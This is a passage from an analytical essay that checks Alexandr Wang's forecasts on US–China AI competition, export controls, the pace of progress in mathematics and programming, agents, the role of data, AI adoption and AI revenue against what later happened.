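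That would be an important mistake, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 and H20s for some time after that. The number supports the view that DeepSeek had far more computing power than its $5.6 million figure suggested, but it does not show that DeepSeek evaded the controls on the scale Wang described. Whether DeepSeek had any banned H100s remains in dispute. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that it had "large volumes" of them, and Nvidia replied that its review had found only lawfully acquired H800s.

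### Whether export controls would limit China

Wang was clearer about the effect of the chip controls. He said in Davos that the controls already in place would limit China "on a go forward basis", however many chips DeepSeek had.

An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, but expected the gap to widen as American companies installed newer chips. Mok notes that DeepSeek itself named the chip shortage as its main constraint and said it had a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. Gregory Allen, who later interviewed Wang at CSIS, told a House committee that there was some merit in the argument that the controls had failed, but he rejected the claim that developers of powerful AI do not need large numbers of advanced chips.

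Later testimony mostly supports Wang. Miller (2025) told the Senate in December that America had "a substantial lead in computing power", while China led in electricity. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said computing power was the only input on which China was meaningfully behind. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that the US would have the decisive advantage if the race depended on computing power alone.

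But by January 2026 the US government had decided to loosen the controls and let Nvidia resume selling advanced AI chips to China, a decision Anthropic's Dario Amodei called "a big mistake", according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Wang had based his forecast on the earlier rules, and he could reasonably argue that weaker ones would have less effect.

He had also given ChinaTalk a specific warning sign. By his figures, Huawei was making about 100,000 AI chips a quarter in mid-2024 and Nvidia about a million, and he said the US should worry if Nvidia's ten-to-one lead shrank to three to one. This is one of the few thresholds Wang ever gave, and China does not appear to have reached it. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, or 50,000 a quarter. Even if Huawei had made four times that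 number, Nvidia would still have made five times as many as Huawei at its 2024 rate, and Nvidia's production has grown a great deal since.

Wang seems to have realised that counting chips is a crude measure. He told CSIS that a new Huawei system delivered about twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading system while using five times the electricity. He called this "almost a perfect trade" for China, which can build power stations quickly. But Huawei's system links roughly five times as many chips, so the trade only works if Huawei can make enough of them. To increase production, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, according to Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser.

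### How far behind China has been

The best way to settle the argument between Wang and Porat is to measure how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. Epoch AI did this with its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch reported in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

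Four months is also the time between OpenAI's preview of o1 and the release of R1. Wang therefore declared parity around the time China was closest, and mistook an unusually small gap for the end of the race. Porat's "year-plus" was within the historical range but well above the average.

Scores on a single benchmark can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9% in January 2024 and by less than 2% in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. Weaker models can most easily seem as good as the best one in chat, because many models now answer everyday questions well enough that voters struggle to tell them apart.

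The gap between American and Chinese models is clearer on harder tasks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had an interest in promoting American AI, but CAISI's results agree with Epoch's.

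Wang's 2023 description of China has held up better than his 2025 one. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress that China was "a fast-following adversary", nearly the phrase Wang had used in December 2023. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best publicly released American models, and the leading American labs have stronger models they have not released.

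A lag of several months can matter less than it sounds, because China's military or its companies could still do a great deal with the models Americans were using last spring. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a practical tool and were not aiming for AGI. Wang had made a similar point to Kantrowitz when he predicted that China would put AI into its military faster than the US, despite having weaker technology. He acknowledged that the Chinese military's secrecy made this hard to track, and the prediction is just as hard to score now.

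### The contest for other countries

Wang's first prediction for 2025 was that the rivalry would spread to exports. He told Kantrowitz that people would talk much more about whose AI the rest of the world adopted. He called most countries "geopolitical swing states". His example was the United Arab Emirates, which chose Microsoft's technology over Huawei's after the Biden administration pressed it to pick between them. He thought the trend strongly favoured the US, but warned that China might win countries over as it had with its Belt and Road programme, by offering technology, construction and loans together.

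Wang was right about the contest between the US and China. Within weeks DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's store in the US and 51 other countries, according to Mok. In May 2025 executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD urged the Senate to promote exports of American AI chips, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. In July President Trump ordered officials to support the export of complete American packages of chips, models and applications, similar to the "total package" that Wang had wanted the US to match. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new global organisation for AI cooperation.

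Wang's confidence that the trend favoured the US proved less justified. Most countries still wanted American chips, but DeepSeek and Alibaba gave their models away, and developers around the world built on them.

This also weakened Wang's forecast, made to the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2025, that swing states "will soon be forced to choose" between Western technology and technology controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines. By early 2025 the American search company Perplexity was running DeepSeek's model in American and European data centres, and Microsoft was offering it to customers on its cloud service. A government can likewise run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American cloud. The choice Wang described is more realistic for data centres, which cost billions and tie a country to a supplier for years,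 than for the models that run in them.

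## His forecasts about the pace of progress and the use of AI

Wang has been better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how soon people would use it. He correctly predicted rapid gains in mathematics and programming, but most of his predictions for 2025 were premature. His largest economic forecast, a trillion dollars of revenue, had no firm date.

### Mathematics and programming

At CSIS in May 2025, Wang said that around 2016 he and other researchers had discussed when AI would beat the best competitive programmers and mathematicians. They used to guess 30, 40 or 50 years. "But it turns out it was less than a decade," he said. Wang had competed in mathematics at school, and when his host asked how he would do against the models now, he said he could no longer beat them.

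He had learned the opposite lesson from self-driving cars, which took about five times as long to arrive as enthusiasts promised. Having seen both forecasts fail, he had good reason to give wide ranges, so the two-year window he gave at Davos looks narrow.

He was slightly early in saying that AI had beaten the best humans. The usual test in mathematics is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students attempt six very hard problems for up to 42 points. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, enough for silver, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computers needed two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later an advanced version of Google's Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the students'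 time limit of four and a half hours. About 8% of contestants win gold, so Gemini was among the best but not clearly ahead of them. In July 2026 a model built by the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

Programming followed a similar path. At the 2025 world finals for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes. But five students finished ahead of OpenAI at that year's olympiad for schools, and one programmer beat it at a contest run by the Japanese site AtCoder. In 2026, OpenAI's AI beat every finalist at AtCoder, scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive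 programming contest* (2026). An OpenAI researcher said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. So AI overtook the best competitors about a year after Wang said it had, but decades before he and his colleagues had once expected.

Wang's own forecast about the Olympiad was good. In mid-2024 he told ChinaTalk that AI was getting "pretty close" to solving problems at that level, citing reports of an unreleased OpenAI project called Q*. Google's AI reached silver-medal level within weeks. Wang had read the research news correctly, which is easier than forecasting progress several years ahead.

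In the same interview he said he saw no scenario in which AI hit a "really big wall" and stopped for good. Almost any later progress would have confirmed this, but the forecast was more informative when he repeated it in December 2024, because many people in the industry then thought gains were running out. He was right. By November 2026 OpenAI had used AI to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Levent Alpoge had announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

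Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the expert test on which no model reached 10% in January 2025, have also risen. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.9% without tools such as web search. That model is several releases old, so the best current score is probably higher. The paper that introduced the exam, which lists Wang among its authors, called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. If Voss's figure is right, models working without tools did not pass 50% by then. Voss adds that human experts still lead by more than 40 points, presumably when each answers in their own field.

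Another of his 2024 forecasts was less successful. He told an audience at Andreessen Horowitz that research was about to matter more than engineering, and that the labs would diverge as each pursued its own ideas. Research did matter more, as the reasoning models that began with o1 drove much of the progress in 2025. But the labs stayed close together. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, and Google and OpenAI both scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad.

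### Agents and armies in 2025

In September 2024 Wang complained that no agent really worked. Three months later he told Kantrowitz that 2025 would bring something like a "ChatGPT moment" for agents. He expected a simple product to catch on with consumers even if it didn't impress engineers. He thought a start-up would probably build it, because finding the right design would take a lot of experimenting. His test was whether people would begin handing an agent whole tasks they would otherwise do themselves, such as arranging travel, managing a calendar or making a presentation.

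Several companies released AI agents in 2025. In January, OpenAI launched Operator, which uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. In March, the start-up Manus attracted a surge of interest with a more general agent. Neither came into everyday public use as ChatGPT had.

Agents that write software did take off. A customer of the start-up Replit types a sentence, and the company's agent designs, writes, tests and hosts the application. Platformer reported that Replit earned $2.8 million in 2024 and that in 2026 it expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by year-end. Investors had already valued Replit at about $3 billion in late 2025, though Platformer dates the boom to 2026.

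Wang was therefore right that a start-up could succeed by taking over a whole task, but he was about a year early and had the wrong tasks in mind. Replit's success also comes only partly from consumers, since the company says that 85% of the Fortune 500 build on it.

Wang also predicted that in 2025 several militaries would use AI agents in active conflicts "to great effect". A fair test of this forecast would require that at least three militaries used software that carries out several steps with tools in a real war, with some evidence that it changed results. Wang expected the gains to come mostly behind the front line. He said that 80% of the effort in any war goes into things like manufacturing, supply and processing information, and that agents could sift the terabytes of data that armies collect but cannot read. He thought agents that fly drones were more speculative and said he was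 not comfortable with them.

Little public evidence from 2025 meets this test. The clearest example of military agents was Scale's Thunderforge, which helped plan operations for American forces in the Pacific, but those forces were not at war. Ukraine and Russia both used drones that could steer themselves towards a target, but their guidance software is much narrower than an agent. Secret projects may have gone further. Still, in May 2025 Wang told CSIS that the Pentagon lacked the basic infrastructure for AI and needed to "just start building" its more ambitious ideas.

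The prediction also clashed with his view in mid-2024, when he told ChinaTalk that AI was spreading through national security "incredibly slowly" and that he had very little hope of this changing without a crisis. He blamed cautious officials, slow budgets and complicated purchasing rules, all of which remained in December. He may have thought that countries already at war were in enough of a crisis, since he told Kantrowitz that desperate countries would do whatever they needed to. His earlier, more pessimistic view was more accurate, at least for 2025.

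### Data against computing power

In Kantrowitz's summary, Wang was also confident that scaling up AI would depend more on data than on computing power. It is hard to say what would count as this prediction coming true, because labs improve both at once and rarely publish how much each contributed.

Spending is only a rough guide, but it suggests the opposite. Meta's capital spending on AI was $72.2 billion in 2025, with $115 billion to $135 billion planned for 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Meta (NASDAQ*. Wang wrote in his letter to Trump that leading companies spend half as much on data as on computing power. At that ratio, Meta would have spent about $36 billion on data in 2025, two and a half times what it paid for its stake in Scale. By September 2025 Wang himself was boasting that Meta's business could support "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute", Fortune (2025) reported.

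This does not settle the matter, because chips can cost more than data and still be less of a bottleneck. Meta also uses many of its chips to run products for billions of people rather than to train models.

Wang's claim that nearly every improvement in post-training needs some expert-made frontier data is a better test of his view. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a strong counterexample called R1-Zero. The company started with a model that had already learned from internet text, then gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made a batch of attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. This method, called reinforcement learning, didn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. The model's score on a competition for strong American school students rose from about 16% to more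 than 70%.

R1-Zero weakens Wang's argument that models have nothing to learn from when a financial analyst's thoughts go unrecorded. When a computer can check the answer, a model can try its own reasoning and keep what works. R1-Zero also counts against his description of synthetic data as a one-time gain. Checking the answers adds new information by separating good attempts from bad ones, and the improved model can then learn from harder problems.

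Wang has a reasonable defence. People wrote the problems, the answers and the text that R1-Zero originally learned from. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek used thousands of readable worked examples to train R1, the version it released for general use. Wang had also said in mid-2024, months before R1-Zero, that experts have to build the training environments, so he did not invent that argument in response to the model.

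If worked examples, answer keys and training environments all count as expert data, this defence is so broad that hardly any result could prove him wrong. It is more useful to ask how much expert work each improvement takes, and R1-Zero needed far less than one would expect from his argument.

Google's 2025 Olympiad model, one of the most successful systems of the year, is better evidence for him. Luong and Lockhart say it combined new reinforcement learning methods with a curated collection of high-quality solutions, and they thank about 50 experts for providing data and evaluations.

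Experts also remained in demand in 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist data companies to produce just 206 tasks for a new benchmark. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test from its index because the top models had nearly mastered it. It added long office projects built by industry experts and a document test from Surge AI, a competitor of Scale. These benchmarks test models rather than train them, but they draw on much the same expertise as training data. They also fit Wang's remark to TIME in April 2025 that data workers concentrate on whatever models are still bad at.

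His claim therefore holds best where no computer can check the work. A program can verify a proof or run code, but a person has to judge whether a presentation would persuade a client. This may partly explain why models can solve famous mathematics problems but none, as Hong found, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

### How people have put AI to work

Wang predicted that businesses would adopt AI "way slower than most people expect", which is hard to score without knowing what most people expected. He thought competition would eventually force companies to adopt it, and he advised Scale's corporate customers to plan for several years of investment before large gains. His example of fast adoption was Apple's plan to build AI into its devices, which he said would spread through the economy "incredibly quickly". The following March, Apple postponed its main upgrade to Siri, so he was too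 optimistic about the one product he named.

AI adoption has been very uneven. Google's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing more than 30% of the company's new code, and Replit claims that its engineers nearly tripled their output in six months of 2026. But Kan and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI's impact was "nowhere near evenly distributed" across the economy, and expected the gap to widen. Wang was broadly right about the economy as a whole, but software companies moved faster than his forecast suggested.

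In April 2025, TIME asked Wang which of his unusual views would be mainstream in about five years. He said that people would increasingly become managers and overseers of AI agents, which would do more and more of the work of businesses and governments. At CSIS, he described this as a move from processes in which a person carries out every step to ones in which a person watches and intervenes. He told TIME that making this change smoothly would be very difficult.

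The prediction runs to about 2030, and so far software engineers come closest to working the way it describes. Overseers still have plenty to do because even the best models sometimes fail at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a first try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related prompts. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

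Small error rates like these add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so this estimate is pessimistic, but an agent that seems almost perfect in a demonstration may still need a supervisor.

In September 2025, Wang said on the technology programme TBPN that every engineer, including him, was writing code that would be obsolete within five years, Fortune reported. He said that all the code he had ever written "will be replaced by what will be produced by an AI model". Storyboard18 gives a weaker version, in which AI will be capable of producing that code. Whether AI actually replaces it depends on whether Scale and his other former employers rewrite it, and outsiders cannot see most of it.

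The weaker version of his forecast looks likely to come true, since AI can already beat the best competitive programmers and build complete applications, and four years remain. But AI is not equally good at all kinds of programming. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at software engineering, even though it had the highest overall score on their benchmark.

He also advised 13-year-olds to spend all their time "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI, because 10,000 hours of practice would give them a huge advantage. At eight hours every day, that would take until early 2029, just after the end of the period in which he expects AGI. The advice makes most sense if people are still directing AI systems then.

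### A trillion dollars of revenue

Wang based his revenue forecast at Davos on an estimate that language models were bringing in $10 billion to $20 billion a year, according to GoTranscript's transcript. He said it stood to reason that revenue would reach $1 trillion or more if AI was on the way to AGI or superintelligence. His "two to four" years may have referred only to AGI, so it would be unfair to treat them as a deadline for the revenue forecast.

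Going from $10 billion to $1 trillion in four years would require 100-fold growth, or about 3.2-fold a year. Starting from $20 billion would require 50-fold growth, or about 2.7-fold a year.

| Date | Starting from $10 billion | Starting from $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $32 billion | $53 billion |
| January 2027 | $100 billion | $141 billion |
| January 2028 | $316 billion | $376 billion |
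| January 2029 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

The first year was roughly on track. OpenAI and Anthropic alone ended 2025 with combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of about $30 billion. A two-year path would have required revenue to grow seven- to tenfold each year and reach $1 trillion by January 2027, which will not happen. In *GDPx*, published in November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) still place the first trillion dollars of AI revenue in the future and expect it to come from a few industries that can profit from the strongest models.

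Falling prices make the forecast harder to meet, because if customers only wanted the same abilities each year, they would have to use vastly more AI for revenue to stay level. Wang told Andreessen Horowitz in September 2024 that the price of using a model had fallen about 100-fold in two years, and he concluded that renting out models would probably be a "relatively mediocre long-term business". He expected better profits for chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that built good applications.

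At Davos he argued, more convincingly, that simple uses would go to cheap or free models, while customers would pay extra for advanced abilities. Prices at the end of 2026 fit this fairly well. Kan and colleagues say that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, which suggests that a company with one of the best models can still charge a lot for it.

Wang also underestimated how much the largest companies would invest to pursue this revenue. In September 2024 he spoke of perhaps $20 billion to $30 billion of extra capital spending a year and thought the companies could recover it "pretty easily", in the worst case by improving their existing businesses. Meta's planned increase for 2026 alone is $43 billion to $63 billion. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".
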